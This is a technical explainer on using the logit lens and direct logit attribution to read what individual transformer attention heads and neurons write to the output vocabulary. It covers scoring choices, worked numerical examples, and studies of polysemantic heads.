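# Reading what individual transformer components write with the logit lens, and its limits for polysemantic attention heads

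## What a component writes and how the logit lens reads it

The logit lens is a technique for inspecting language models. An analyst multiplies a vector from inside the model by the matrix the model uses to produce its output, then reads the result as scores for words and word fragments. Researchers first used the technique on the state of the whole model after each layer. Applying it to the output of a single component, such as an attention head, shows which words that component makes more or less likely. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into steps that people can follow.

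A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its vocabulary is fixed, and GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which much of this work began, has 50,257 tokens. The model computes a logit, an unnormalised score, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Almost all current language models use the transformer architecture.

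### The residual stream

A transformer first looks up an embedding for each token, a vector with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, followed by an MLP layer, which is a small feed-forward network. Each head and MLP layer computes an output and adds it to the vector. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream, and anything that adds to it (a head, an MLP layer, or a single neuron within an MLP layer) is called a component.

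The term "residual stream" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Components "read" from it by a linear projection and "write" to it by addition. What a component writes stays in the sum unless a later component writes the opposite.

An MLP layer acts on each position separately, while an attention head moves information from one position to another. In the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", for example, the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at "of". Any information it has stored about the tower is at earlier positions, and only attention can move it to "of".

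### What a head or a neuron adds

Elhage and colleagues break the work of a head into three steps. The head multiplies the stream vector $x_j$ at each position $j$ by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a short value vector. It then mixes the value vectors of all positions up to the current one, $i$, using attention weights $a_{ij}$ that are positive and add up to one. Finally it multiplies the mixture by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the width of the stream. In the row-vector notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the output of head $h$ at position $i$ is

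$$o^{h}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a^{h}_{ij}\,x_j W^{h}_V W^{h}_O .$$

Textbooks usually stack the results of all heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same total, written as a sum of separate head outputs. This split defines an output for each head, which can then be inspected.

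In the formula, the attention weights determine where the head takes information from, and the product $W_V W_O$ determines how it transforms that information. Looking only at the attention weights can therefore be misleading. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes a head that attends to "Paris" and produces "France", and also a head that attends strongly to some position but writes nothing in the direction of the answer.

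The head dimension limits what one head can write. The value vector has only that many entries, often 64 or 128, so every output is a weighted sum of the same 64 or 128 rows of $W_O$, and the rank of $W_V W_O$ cannot exceed the head dimension. With a head dimension of 64 and GPT-2's vocabulary, 64 numbers determine the head's effect on more than 50,000 logits. The head therefore cannot set each logit independently, and if two tokens' unembedding directions are similar within the head's output subspace, it raises or lowers their logits together.

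*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) connects this limit with the observation that a head tends to handle only one category of facts. The connection is plausible but weak, since 64 dimensions can easily hold more than one category.

Analysts can also examine the subspace without running the model on any text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) projects the output direction of every token onto a head's subspace and treats the tokens with the longest projections as typical of that head. The head's weights favour these tokens, but what the head writes on a particular prompt also depends on the value vectors and the attention weights.

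Neurons are simpler than attention heads. An MLP layer multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and uses the resulting activations to weight the rows of an output matrix. Each neuron therefore writes one fixed vector, its row of the output matrix, scaled by its activation. Its list of favoured tokens is the same on every prompt, except that a negative activation reverses the order. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the example of a neuron that boosts "press", "news" and "media" together. A head has no such fixed list, which causes most of the difficulty in labelling heads.

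### From the final vector to the logits

After the last layer the model normalises the stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. Each row of this matrix is one token's direction, and the dot product of that direction with the normalised vector is the token's logit. (Some authors write the matrix the other way round, with tokens as columns.)

The normalisation is the only obstacle to treating all this as plain addition. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Everything except the division is linear up to a constant. The divisor depends on the whole vector, but on any given prompt it is simply a number, and an analyst can record it and hold it fixed. (Llama 2 and similar models use a variant that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean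 square instead; the same treatment works.) Each token's logit then splits into one term per component:

$$\text{logit}_t=\sum_{c}\langle o_c,d_t\rangle+b_t,\qquad d_t=\frac{\gamma}{s}\odot u_t .$$

Here $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ at the last position, with its mean subtracted if the model subtracts means, and $u_t$ is the unembedding row of token $t$. The learned weights are $\gamma$, the recorded divisor is $s$, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The term $b_t$ collects the learned constants. The sum runs over the embedding, every head and every MLP layer. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so its sum has 157 terms.

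A component's term in the sum is its direct contribution to that token. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses nearly the same expression but first subtracts the average unembedding row from $u_t$, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output.

In an invented example with a three-dimensional stream and no normalisation, the row for "France" is (1, 0, 1) and the row for "Paris" is (0, 1, 1). A head that writes (2, −1, 0) contributes 2 to "France" and −1 to "Paris". A second head writes (−1, 3, 0), which contributes −1 to "France" and 3 to "Paris". Together they give "France" a score of 1 and "Paris" a score of 2, so the model predicts "Paris" even though the first head lowered its score. The logit lens reading of a component shows only that component's contribution, which can favour a different token from the one the model predicts.

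The sum is exact for the forward pass that produced the numbers. It can't be used to predict the logits without the component, because removing the component would change the divisor and the output of every later component that reads from it.

A head's output is also a sum over source positions, so its direct contribution splits into one part per prompt token. Chughtai and colleagues used this split to separate what a head takes from the subject of a sentence ("The Colosseum") from what it takes from the relation ("is in the country of"). *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums these parts over whole spans of the input to compare how much two sources of text influence the next token.

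### From whole layers to single components

The logit lens dates from 2020, when the LessWrong user nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's output step to the residual stream after every layer instead of only after the last. Past the earliest layers, the results often looked like rough guesses at the next token. They got closer to the final prediction in later layers and often matched it well before the last one. Used this way, the lens showed how a prediction formed across layers, but not which part of a layer caused a change.

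A year later, Elhage and colleagues used the same linear structure but shifted the focus. They argued that because the residual stream is only a sum, one should study its terms, and that multiplying out the weights shows how each term connects to the logits. They demonstrated this on transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. The algebra applies unchanged to large models, but their explanations of what the heads were doing are less certain to carry over, and they expected to understand only a small portion of a large model this way.

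Computing these terms component by component is now called direct logit attribution. Papers differ on whom to credit. Chen and colleagues cite the 2020 post, while *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* cites Elhage and colleagues along with 2022 work by Wang and colleagues, which made the method familiar. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. By reading head outputs through the unembedding matrix, they found some heads that raise the correct name's logit and others that lower it.

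Negative contributions are easy to overlook if one prints only the top of the ranking. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a head in a model that places digits in a grid. When a digit already stands in a column, the head lowers that digit's logit for every cell of the column and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns. The head mostly rules out placements, and this effect appears at the bottom of the ranking.

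The most recent broad survey, by Zhang and colleagues (April 2026), places the logit lens under "Vocabulary Projection", one of six families of methods for locating the parts of a model behind a behaviour. This family covers whole residual states, head outputs, neurons, and the directions extracted by sparse autoencoders (separately trained networks that split activations into simpler features). They rate it as lightweight, since it needs no training or labelled data, and rate its causal strength as "correlational". They recommend such methods for screening and for generating hypotheses. Their main reservation is that an internal vector, especially one from an intermediate layer, may not be in a form that the unembedding matrix can decode.

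That rating seems right for the usual inference that a component with a high score is important. It slightly understates how sound the arithmetic is, because a direct contribution is an actual part of the logit. Their formula also applies a softmax to the projected vector, which is natural for a whole residual state but less so for one head, because probabilities computed separately for each head, unlike logit contributions, do not add up to anything the model uses.

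### Attributes and polysemantic heads

To turn a list of 50,000 scores into a description of what a head does, analysts group the tokens by meaning. Chughtai and colleagues use "attribute" for a single fact, such as "basketball" for Kobe Bryant. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a whole category, such as country names or colours, and represents the category by a list of words. The wider sense is more useful for describing components, so here "attribute" means a semantic category of output tokens, given as a list of tokens.

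Basile and colleagues ran trivia questions through Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with about a thousand heads, and looked for the token directions that best account for what each head writes. In one clear example, the first five directions for head 14 of layer 25 were all months: "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". Their algorithm considers many prompts together. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) presents the ordinary logit lens as a single step of an algorithm from the same family, applied to a single example.

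Other labels fit less clearly. The head labeled "Politics" has "COVID" in first place, ahead of "Soviet" and "Obama". Heads also don't always match the categories people would choose. In Pythia-2.8b, another open model, Chughtai and colleagues found a head that extracts basketball and no other sport.

Many heads have several jobs, although a label such as "Months" suggests only one. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) call a head polysemantic if it has multiple unrelated roles. After inspecting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by hand, they estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic. For example, Chughtai and colleagues found that head 31 of layer 13 in Pythia-2.8b is important both when a prompt asks for a sport and when a prompt asks for a country. One could call this a single job, writing members of whatever category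 the prompt names, but at the level of output tokens the head still writes two unrelated lists, depending on the prompt.

An analyst usually uses these tools to find out either which attributes a given head writes or which heads write a given attribute. For the first question, the analyst runs prompts, sorts the tokens and looks for categories that fit. For the second, the analyst starts with a list of tokens for the attribute and gives every head in the model a score that can be compared across heads, as Basile and colleagues did when they ranked the heads of Mistral-7B for country names. A head can rank first for countries and still have sports at the top of its own token list, because the ranking compares heads with one another while the head's list compares tokens within that head.

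## Scoring one component for one output attribute

To compare heads for an attribute such as country names, an analyst needs one number per head, computed in the same way for all of them. The usual score for component $c$ and token list $A$ over $N$ prompts averages the direct contributions defined above:

$$S(c,A)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac1{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\big\langle o_c^{(n)},\;d_t^{(n)}-\bar d^{(n)}\big\rangle .$$

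Here $n$ numbers the prompts, and $\bar d^{(n)}$ is the average of the token directions $d_t^{(n)}$ over the whole vocabulary.

The computation takes little code. TransformerLens, a Python library for this kind of research, has one function that splits the residual stream into single heads and neurons and another that scores each piece for a chosen token, both described on the documentation page *transformer lens.ActivationCache*. Choosing the prompts, tokens and baseline is harder, and some of these choices can change the sign of a score.

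### Prompts and token position

The analyst should check that the prompts lead the model to produce the attribute. Chughtai and colleagues wrote 106 prompts by hand and kept only those for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest logits. They tried to avoid prompts with two valid continuations ("The Eiffel Tower is in" can continue with "Paris" or "France"), answers with synonyms ("football" and "soccer"), and answers that the model could copy from the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 prompts that the model completed correctly from a public collection of facts.

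After this kind of filtering, the scores measure the components only on prompts where the model succeeds, so a head that mainly causes mistakes could go unnoticed.

Basile and colleagues used ordinary trivia questions instead of templates. Such questions are closer to normal use, but only about 6% of the answers in their test set are country names, so most prompts don't call for the attribute. The researchers selected heads on one set of questions and tested them on another, which is good practice with any kind of prompt.

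For next-token prediction, the natural position to score is the last token of the prompt, because only outputs at that position are terms of the answer's logit. What a component writes at earlier positions can affect the answer only through later attention heads, and the direct contribution excludes that effect. For their lists of characteristic tokens, Basile and colleagues averaged each head's output over all tokens of the prompt. This average uses more data and describes what a head tends to write across the whole prompt, including the fixed instruction before the question. However, it is not part of the answer's logit, so it does not measure the head's direct contribution to the answer.

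### Stored outputs and a fixed scale

The analyst runs the model once on each prompt and stores every component's output at the chosen position, together with the divisor $s$ of the final normalisation. Many implementations return only the sum over all heads in a layer. With these, the analyst stores each head's mixed value vector, just before the output matrix, and multiplies it by that head's block of the matrix to get that head's output.

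Every component on a prompt then gets the same divisor, the one from the full run. Calling the model's normalisation function on the head's output instead would compute a new divisor from that output alone, and so erase differences in size. A head that writes (3, 0, 1) and a head that writes (0.03, 0, 0.01) would get practically the same scores, although the second has a hundredth of the effect on the logits. The scores would also no longer add up to the model's logit. Taken literally, the formula in Chughtai and colleagues applies the function in this way, although they note elsewhere that normalisation is only a scaling factor for their purposes.

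Some authors omit the normalisation, as Zhang and colleagues do in their general formula. Without the divisor, contributions keep their proportions within one prompt but are not comparable across prompts. Leaving out the learned weights $\gamma$ distorts the scores more, because these weights scale some entries of the vector more than others, so omitting them can change which tokens score highest.

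### Multiplying by the unembedding rows, and centring

An invented model with three tokens shows why the raw numbers need a baseline. The unembedding rows are (2, 0, 1) for "Paris", (1, 0, 1) for "Rome" and (0, 2, 1) for "May". Head A writes (3, 0, 1), head B writes (0, 2, 3), and the recorded scale is 2. There are no learned weights, biases or other components. Head A's contribution to "Paris" is

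$$\frac{3\cdot 2+0\cdot 0+1\cdot 1}{2}=3.5 .$$

We compute the other entries the same way. We then centre each head's entries by subtracting their mean over the vocabulary, which is 2 for A and about 2.17 for B.

| Token | A, raw | A, centred | B, raw | B, centred | Sum, raw | Sum, centred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.67 | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| Rome | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | −0.67 | 3.5 | −0.67 |
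| May | 0.5 | −1.5 | 3.5 | 1.33 | 4.0 | −0.17 |

Head B makes "Paris" less likely even though it adds 1.5 to the "Paris" logit, because it adds at least 1.5 to every token and 3.5 to "May". The softmax of A's logits alone gives "Paris" a probability of about 79%, and adding B's contributions at the same scale lowers it to about 63%. The centred value of −0.67 therefore has the correct sign for B's support for "Paris", unlike the raw value of 1.5.

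The error comes from the third coordinate. All three rows have a 1 there, so whatever a head writes in that coordinate changes every logit by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax. A real unembedding matrix can also have a shared direction like this. The mean of the dot products equals the dot product with the mean row, so one can subtract the mean row from the matrix once instead of centring the logits each time. Some software does this when it loads a model, and centring again does no harm.

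A centred logit measures support against the average token, and nearly all of the 50,000 or so tokens in a vocabulary are irrelevant to any given prompt. Suppose a head adds 5 to "France", 3 to "Spain" and nothing to any other token. The centred value for "Spain" is almost exactly 3. If the model already favours "France" strongly, however, the head lowers the probability of "Spain", because it helps the main competitor more. For small contributions $C_t$ at a fixed scale, the change in a token's log-probability is approximately

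$$\Delta \log p_t\approx C_t-\sum_u p_u C_u ,$$

where $u$ runs over the vocabulary and $p_u$ are the model's probabilities. The baseline in this formula weights tokens by how likely they are, while centring weights them all equally. Equal weights suit a general description of what a head writes, because the baseline then doesn't depend on what the rest of the model predicts. For the question of why the model chose one answer over another, a direct comparison with the rival answer is better.

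### The difference between two tokens

The contrast between tokens $t$ and $u$ is $C_t-C_u$. Any shift common to all logits cancels, so centring first doesn't change the contrast. In the example, the contrast between "Paris" and "May" is 3 for head A and −2 for head B. These sum to 1, which is the margin by which "Paris" wins.

The subtraction also removes any effect a head has equally on both tokens. For example, "Paris" minus "Rome" is 0 for head B, although B pushes both cities down relative to "May". Chughtai and colleagues raise this objection to Wang and colleagues' work on names in GPT-2 small, which used the difference between the two names' logits. That difference isolates how the model picks the right name but doesn't measure how it comes to produce a name at all.

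A trained model small enough to inspect completely shows the same thing. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer models on a symbolic version of that task, with six names, no MLP layers and no normalisation. A model with one head gave each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about one half, while a model with two heads solved all 60 possible sequences. Adhikari projected each head's output onto the directions of the correct name, the wrong name, their sum and their difference. The first head's output was closest to the sum, and the second head's was closest to the difference.

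Scoring the heads by the contrast between the two names would give most of the credit to the second head and very little to the first, although the first does much to raise the two names above the other four. The two roles are not completely separate, because the second head also writes something along the sum. The model is also tiny and trained for a single task, so this example shows what a contrast can hide but not how often this happens in a large language model. It is easy to report the two centred logits next to their difference.

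### Negative contributions

A contrast can also be large because a head lowers the rival token, as Ortu and colleagues found in 2024. They studied GPT-2 small on prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Here the factual answer is "Apple" and the counterfactual one is "Google". The model ranked the counterfactual answer above the factual one in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

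Each head's score was its contribution to the counterfactual token minus its contribution to the factual token at the last position. Several heads in layers 9 and 10 had large positive scores, which favour the counterfactual token, "Google". The two heads with large negative scores, head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, together accounted for about 70% of all negative contributions in the network.

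These two heads favour the factual answer, "Apple", by lowering the logit of the counterfactual answer, "Google", rather than by retrieving "Apple", as one might expect. Their contributions to the "Apple" logit were below the average for their layers. Their contributions to the "Google" logit were −1.13 and −1.05, the lowest of any head in the model. They also attended mainly to the word "Google" in the prompt, as did the heads that promote "Google".

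Ortu and colleagues' formula for heads includes neither normalisation nor centring, so a raw value of −1.13 could in principle include a shift common to all tokens. Their interventions make the interpretation more convincing. When they multiplied these two heads' attention weight on the counterfactual word by five, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to about 50%. If the heads copied the word they attend to, more attention would have produced more counterfactual answers. Ablating both heads (replacing their outputs so that they no longer carry their usual information) cut the factual share from 4.13% to 0.65%. McDougall and colleagues had already described the same two heads as suppressing copying. In Pythia-6.9B, a much larger model, the same change to three heads' attention weights raised the factual share from 30% to about 50%.

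Ranking heads by their largest positive contribution to "Apple" would miss both heads. The example in the TransformerLens documentation has this weakness because it picks the "most important" component by taking the maximum. Ranking by absolute value finds the suppressing heads, but the analyst still needs the sign to interpret their contributions.

### Splitting a head's contribution by source token

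Ortu and colleagues used attention weights to show where the heads take their information from. The algebra of the head allows a more direct measurement. At the last position $i$, the head's output is a weighted sum over source positions $j$, so its contribution to token $t$ is

$$\langle o^h_i,d_t\rangle=\Big\langle \sum_{j\le i}a^h_{ij}\,x_jW^h_VW^h_O,\;d_t\Big\rangle=\sum_{j\le i}a^h_{ij}\,\big\langle x_jW^h_VW^h_O,\;d_t\big\rangle .$$

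The second step uses only the linearity of the dot product. Here $x_j$ is the stream vector the head receives, after the normalisation at the start of the layer. Each term on the right is the part of the contribution that comes from position $j$. The parts add up only if they all use the scale of the full run. If the model subtracts means in its final normalisation or the analyst centres the logits, applying the same operation to each part separately preserves the sum.

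Suppose head A in the example divides its attention equally between two prompt tokens, and the output matrix maps their value vectors to (5, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 2). Half of each gives (2.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1), which add up to A's output of (3, 0, 1). The raw contributions to "Paris" are 2.5 from the first token and 1 from the second. After centring, they are 1.25 and 0.25, so the first token contributes five times as much as the second despite receiving the same attention.

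Without the attention weight, the factor $\langle x_jW_VW_O,d_t\rangle$ gives the contribution the head would make if it attended only to position $j$. Chughtai and colleagues compute this at the last token of a subject to see which facts about the subject a head would extract. They rightly include only heads that do attend to the subject, since for other heads the result would describe a situation that never occurs.

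They also used the split between subject and relation to distinguish subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads. They warn that the split can mislead in longer texts, because a contribution from position $j$ is computed from the stream vector there, and earlier layers may have moved information into that vector from other positions. Even in their short prompts, subject information reached the relation tokens.

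### From tokens to an attribute

The simplest way to combine the centred logits into one score for the attribute is to average them over the listed tokens. The mean is linear, so the score equals a single dot product with the average direction of those tokens, and the scores of all components, or of all source tokens within a head, can still be added together. In the example, the score for cities is the mean over "Paris" and "Rome", which is 0.75 for head A and −0.67 for head B.

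The maximum over the list finds heads that write only one member of the category. Suppose the list has 50 sports, one head adds 5 to "basketball" and nothing to the others, and a second head adds 0.5 to every sport. The mean is 0.1 for the first head and 0.5 for the second, while the maximum is 5 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The two scores rank the heads in opposite orders because the mean favours heads that write the whole category. The maximum has two drawbacks. It tends to grow with the length of the list even when the contributions are noise, and it rarely shows suppression, because a single positive value hides all the negative ones.

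For their overview of heads, Chughtai and colleagues chose something in between, reporting the contribution to the correct answer and, separately, the mean of the five largest contributions, by magnitude, to other answers in the category. When there is a correct answer, it makes sense to report it separately, because a head that raises the logit for "Italy" on a question about the Colosseum may or may not raise the logits for all other countries as much.

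The list needs careful preparation. Chughtai and colleagues had GPT-4 propose words for each category, then filtered the lists by hand, for example removing entries that begin with "the". In GPT-2 and many other models, a word with a space before it is a different token from the same word without one, and after a prompt that ends in "of", the relevant token is usually the one with the space.

Many words consist of several tokens, and only the first can be the next token. The first token can stand in for the whole word if it identifies that word. Chughtai and colleagues therefore used only answers whose first token is mostly unique, and dropped those whose first token is a single character. Ortu and colleagues accepted only single-token answers. Basile and colleagues initially had no such rule when they searched for heads that write sentiment words in Gemma3-12B, an open-weight model from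 Google. The pieces of split words led their algorithm to heads that specialise in writing individual letters and are unrelated to sentiment, so they restricted the list to single-token words.

The single-token restriction also biases the score towards common words. Tokenisers tend to give frequent words their own token and split rare ones, so a single-token list of countries over-represents those that appear often in text. The score may therefore not hold for rarer members of the category.

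### Aggregating over a dataset

The contributions on a single prompt are exact, but they describe only that run. A head may write "France" because the prompt asks for a country, or because the prompt mentions Paris. Telling these explanations apart requires more prompts. There are two common ways to combine contributions across prompts, and Basile and colleagues use both as baselines for their own method.

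The first rule counts top tokens. For each prompt, the analyst takes the five tokens with the highest logits in the head's output, then lists the tokens that appear most often across prompts. This requires no word list, so it is useful for finding out what a given head writes. The logits don't have to be centred or scaled, because subtracting a constant from all of them, or dividing them all by the same positive number, leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. The analyst does have to apply the learned weights $\gamma$ and, in models that subtract the mean of the vector's entries, that subtraction too, because leaving out either can change which tokens reach the top five.

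The results can be hard to read. For the "Months" head in Mistral-7B (layer 25, head 14), counting gave "Sunday", "breakfast", "Oct", "October" and "February". For a head labelled "Numbers", it gave "8", "u", "u", "n" and "9", where the two "u"s are presumably different tokens that look alike. Basile and colleagues call such lists noisy and redundant.

Part of the problem comes from counting single tokens. If a head raises a different five of sixty countries on each prompt, no country collects many counts, and a filler token that reaches the top five on half the prompts gets a higher count than any of them. Where a word list is available, one can instead count the prompts on which at least one listed token reaches the top five. Counting also ignores how strongly the head raises each token, so a token in sixth place on every prompt gets no counts, and a token that leads by a wide margin counts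 no more than one that barely reaches the top five. It also misses suppression unless one counts the lowest tokens too.

The second rule averages the logits of an attribute's token list over all prompts, as in the formula at the start of this section. Basile and colleagues used it to rank the heads of Mistral-7B for country names. It keeps the logits' sizes and signs, and its scores can be compared across heads, but they depend on the word list and on every earlier choice. As they describe it, the score is the plain mean logit, so a head that raises all logits together would rank equally high for countries and colours unless the logits are centred.

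The head's output on each prompt must also be scaled correctly. Chughtai and colleagues note that the size of the residual stream varies slightly between prompts, and that this alone changes a head's contributions. Averaging the head outputs before multiplying by the unembedding matrix saves computation, but it requires dividing each output by its own prompt's divisor before averaging.

An average score of 1 may come from a contribution of 1 on every prompt, or from 10 on a tenth of the prompts and nothing on the rest. Both rules have trouble with the second kind of head, since irrelevant prompts easily outnumber the relevant ones. It is therefore worth keeping the value for each prompt and reporting the spread next to the mean.

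A head's average contribution to an attribute depends partly on the size of the vectors it writes, so a head that writes large vectors can outrank a more specialised head that writes small ones. Dividing each contribution by the length of the head's output measures how much of that output lies in the attribute's direction. The divided score is better for deciding how to label a head, while the undivided score is better for finding which heads directly affect the answer.

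### Checking the sum

Before interpreting any score, the analyst should check that the contributions of all components to one token on one prompt add up to the model's logit for that token, up to rounding. In the three-token example, the total for "Paris" is 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. After centring, the total must match the centred logit of 0.83.

If the numbers don't match, a term is missing or has the wrong scale. The embedding is easy to forget, and in models such as GPT-2 so is the separate vector that encodes the token's position. Biases are also commonly missed. An attention layer may add a bias that belongs to no single head, MLP layers have their own, and the final normalisation may have a bias that, multiplied by a token's unembedding row, adds a fixed amount to that token's logit. Some models also add a bias to the value vectors. Because the attention weights sum to one, this bias adds the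 same vector to a head's output on every prompt. One can count it as part of the head or with the other biases, but not both.

Newer architectures can require extra steps. If a model normalises a layer's output before adding it to the stream, each head's output needs the same normalisation, again with the divisor from the full run. If a model applies a non-linear cap to its final logits, the contributions add up to the value before the cap.

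The check catches arithmetic errors, but not a poor word list or a token missing its leading space. It also misses a forgotten centring step, because raw contributions pass the check too.

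## Finding out whether a head does more than one job

A high score for two attributes does not prove that a head has two jobs. Head 31 of layer 13 in Pythia-2.8b, for example, contributes to both sports and countries, and this has three possible explanations. The head may do unrelated things in different contexts. It may have one broad job that covers both attributes, so that "sports" and "countries" are both too narrow as labels. Or several heads may do one job together, so that the output of any one of them makes little sense alone.

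The logit lens can give a list of words from different categories in all three cases, so telling the cases apart takes further tests.

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated jobs | Compare the head's attention and outputs across contexts, and ablate it on prompts for each attribute | The outputs form separate groups, and the head matters for each attribute |
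| One broad job | Write down the broad description and try it on cases that neither narrow label covers | The head responds to the new cases as the description predicts |
| One job shared by several heads | Read the heads' outputs separately and added together, then ablate the heads singly and together | The sum is clearer than any single output, or joint ablation does far more damage than the single ablations suggest |

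Whether a head does several unrelated jobs or one broad job depends partly on how we describe what it does. The description "writes nouns" would cover almost any pair of jobs. A broad description is useful only if it also predicts where the head contributes little, so that new prompts can prove it wrong.

### Where the head's information comes from

A head's score for an attribute can change with the subject of the prompt or with the question about that subject. Splitting the score by source token separates the two. Chughtai and colleagues did this for ten relations, such as "plays the sport of". For each relation, they averaged a head's contribution to the right answer over the prompts, separately for the subject's tokens and the relation's tokens. They call it a subject head if the subject part is more than ten times the relation part, a relation head if the relation part is more than ten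 times the subject part, and a mixed head otherwise. They classify heads separately for each relation, so a head's type can differ between relations.

Subject heads write facts about the subject regardless of the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still raises "basketball" considerably. The researchers call this misfiring. An analyst who looks only at scores could mistake it for a second job, because a sports head contributes sports words on prompts about countries, but the head is doing its usual job on a prompt where those words don't help answer the question.

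Relation heads raise the logits of many members of the category the prompt asks for, largely regardless of the subject. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the five strongest relation heads between prompts about different athletes, the model's average performance did not drop. Mixed heads use both the subject and the relation. On "Tom Brady plays the sport of", head 15 of layer 22 adds 0.89 to the logit of "football" from the subject and 0.56 from the relation. The head writes sports words in both cases, so a mixed head need not be polysemantic.

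All three types of head contribute to the right answer in Pythia-2.8b. Among the ten strongest heads on each prompt, 37% were subject heads, 33% relation heads and 30% mixed heads. Subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's centred logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares exclude several components that suppress the answer. Removing the direct contribution of any one of these groups raised the model's loss on all eight relations reported, by between 11% and 714%.

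The threshold of ten is a convention, and Chughtai and colleagues call their boundaries "somewhat arbitrary". The ratio also misses subject information that has already reached the relation's tokens. To measure this, the researchers blocked attention from the earlier relation tokens to the subject. On the Tom Brady prompt, "football" then fell from first to tenth place in the relation part of head 15's output. For a country head, the right answer fell from first to sixteenth on "The Colosseum is in the country of" but stayed first on prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal.

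In the larger Pythia-6.9b, head 6 of layer 26 attends only to the relation but writes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. With the same kind of block, it writes the same set of sports for every player. The ratio alone would classify it as a relation head, even though its output depends on the subject.

Head 31 of layer 13 is a relation head for both sports and countries. To find a better label, Chughtai and colleagues ran 10,000 prompts from CounterFact, a public collection of facts, and listed the 50 tokens the head contributed to most on any prompt. The list begins "locations", "location", "places", "cities". They suggest that the head has one broad job, writing places, and that it also writes sports because many names of places begin with a sport, as in "basketball stadium".

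This explanation could be tested, because a places head should also raise "concert", which begins "concert hall", and should have a much weaker effect on sports that have no venues of their own. The researchers report no such test. The list also gives some reason to doubt the explanation, since it includes "languages", "professions" and "roles", which would fit better if the head responds to whatever category the prompt names.

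Ambiguous words can also make a head appear to have a second job when it doesn't. Head 25 of layer 18 seems to specialise in transport and consumables, but it ranks eighth among the mixed heads on the sport and country prompts. The researchers attribute this to overlapping vocabulary, because "Golf" is also a car and "track" also belongs to railways. It is worth removing ambiguous tokens from the word list and recomputing the score before looking for a second job.

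### Narrow tasks and general text

Prompts written for one task can show only the part of a head's behaviour that the task requires. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied heads that turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". They passed each item's embedding through the model's first MLP layer, the head's value and output matrices and the unembedding matrix. They call a head a successor head if, for more than half of the items, it gives the next item the highest logit among the tokens of the same sequence. The items include numbers, days, months and letters.

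In Pythia-1.4B, head 0 of layer 12 scored eight times as high as the next-highest head, and it was the most important head in the model on all 64 numbered-list prompts the researchers collected. From these tests alone, one would conclude that it is only a successor head.

The researchers then took 128 random passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, the text collection on which the model was trained. At each position they replaced the head's direct contribution with its average and checked whether the model's prediction of the next token got worse. They sorted the positions where it did by four rules:

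- Successor: the next token follows, in an ordered sequence, one of the five tokens to which the head attends most.
- Acronym: the next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most attended token.
- Copying: the next token has already occurred and is among the five most attended tokens.
- Greater-than: the next token comes later in a sequence than one of those five tokens, without being a direct successor.

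Successor cases accounted for 38% of the loss that the head saved, and cases that fitted none of the rules accounted for 29%. When the researchers replaced the head's contribution with one from a random other text instead of the average, the shares were 33% for successor, 11% for acronym, 11% for copying and 10% for greater-than behaviour, leaving about 35% unexplained. In one acronym case, the text "Microsoft Test Manager (" continues with "MT".

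Successor and acronym behaviour look like separate jobs. Greater-than behaviour is less clearly separate from succession because a head that increments imprecisely would produce both. The rules also classify a position by the attended tokens and the correct next token, but don't check which tokens the head's output favours. The shares are therefore estimates that depend on the definitions. The study still shows that more than half of this head's measured benefit came from text that its label does not cover.

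Similar examples appear in a larger, more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used a visualisation tool to examine the model's heads on a broad range of text, including heads that earlier research had studied on a single task. They looked mainly at attention, which a head computes by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to.

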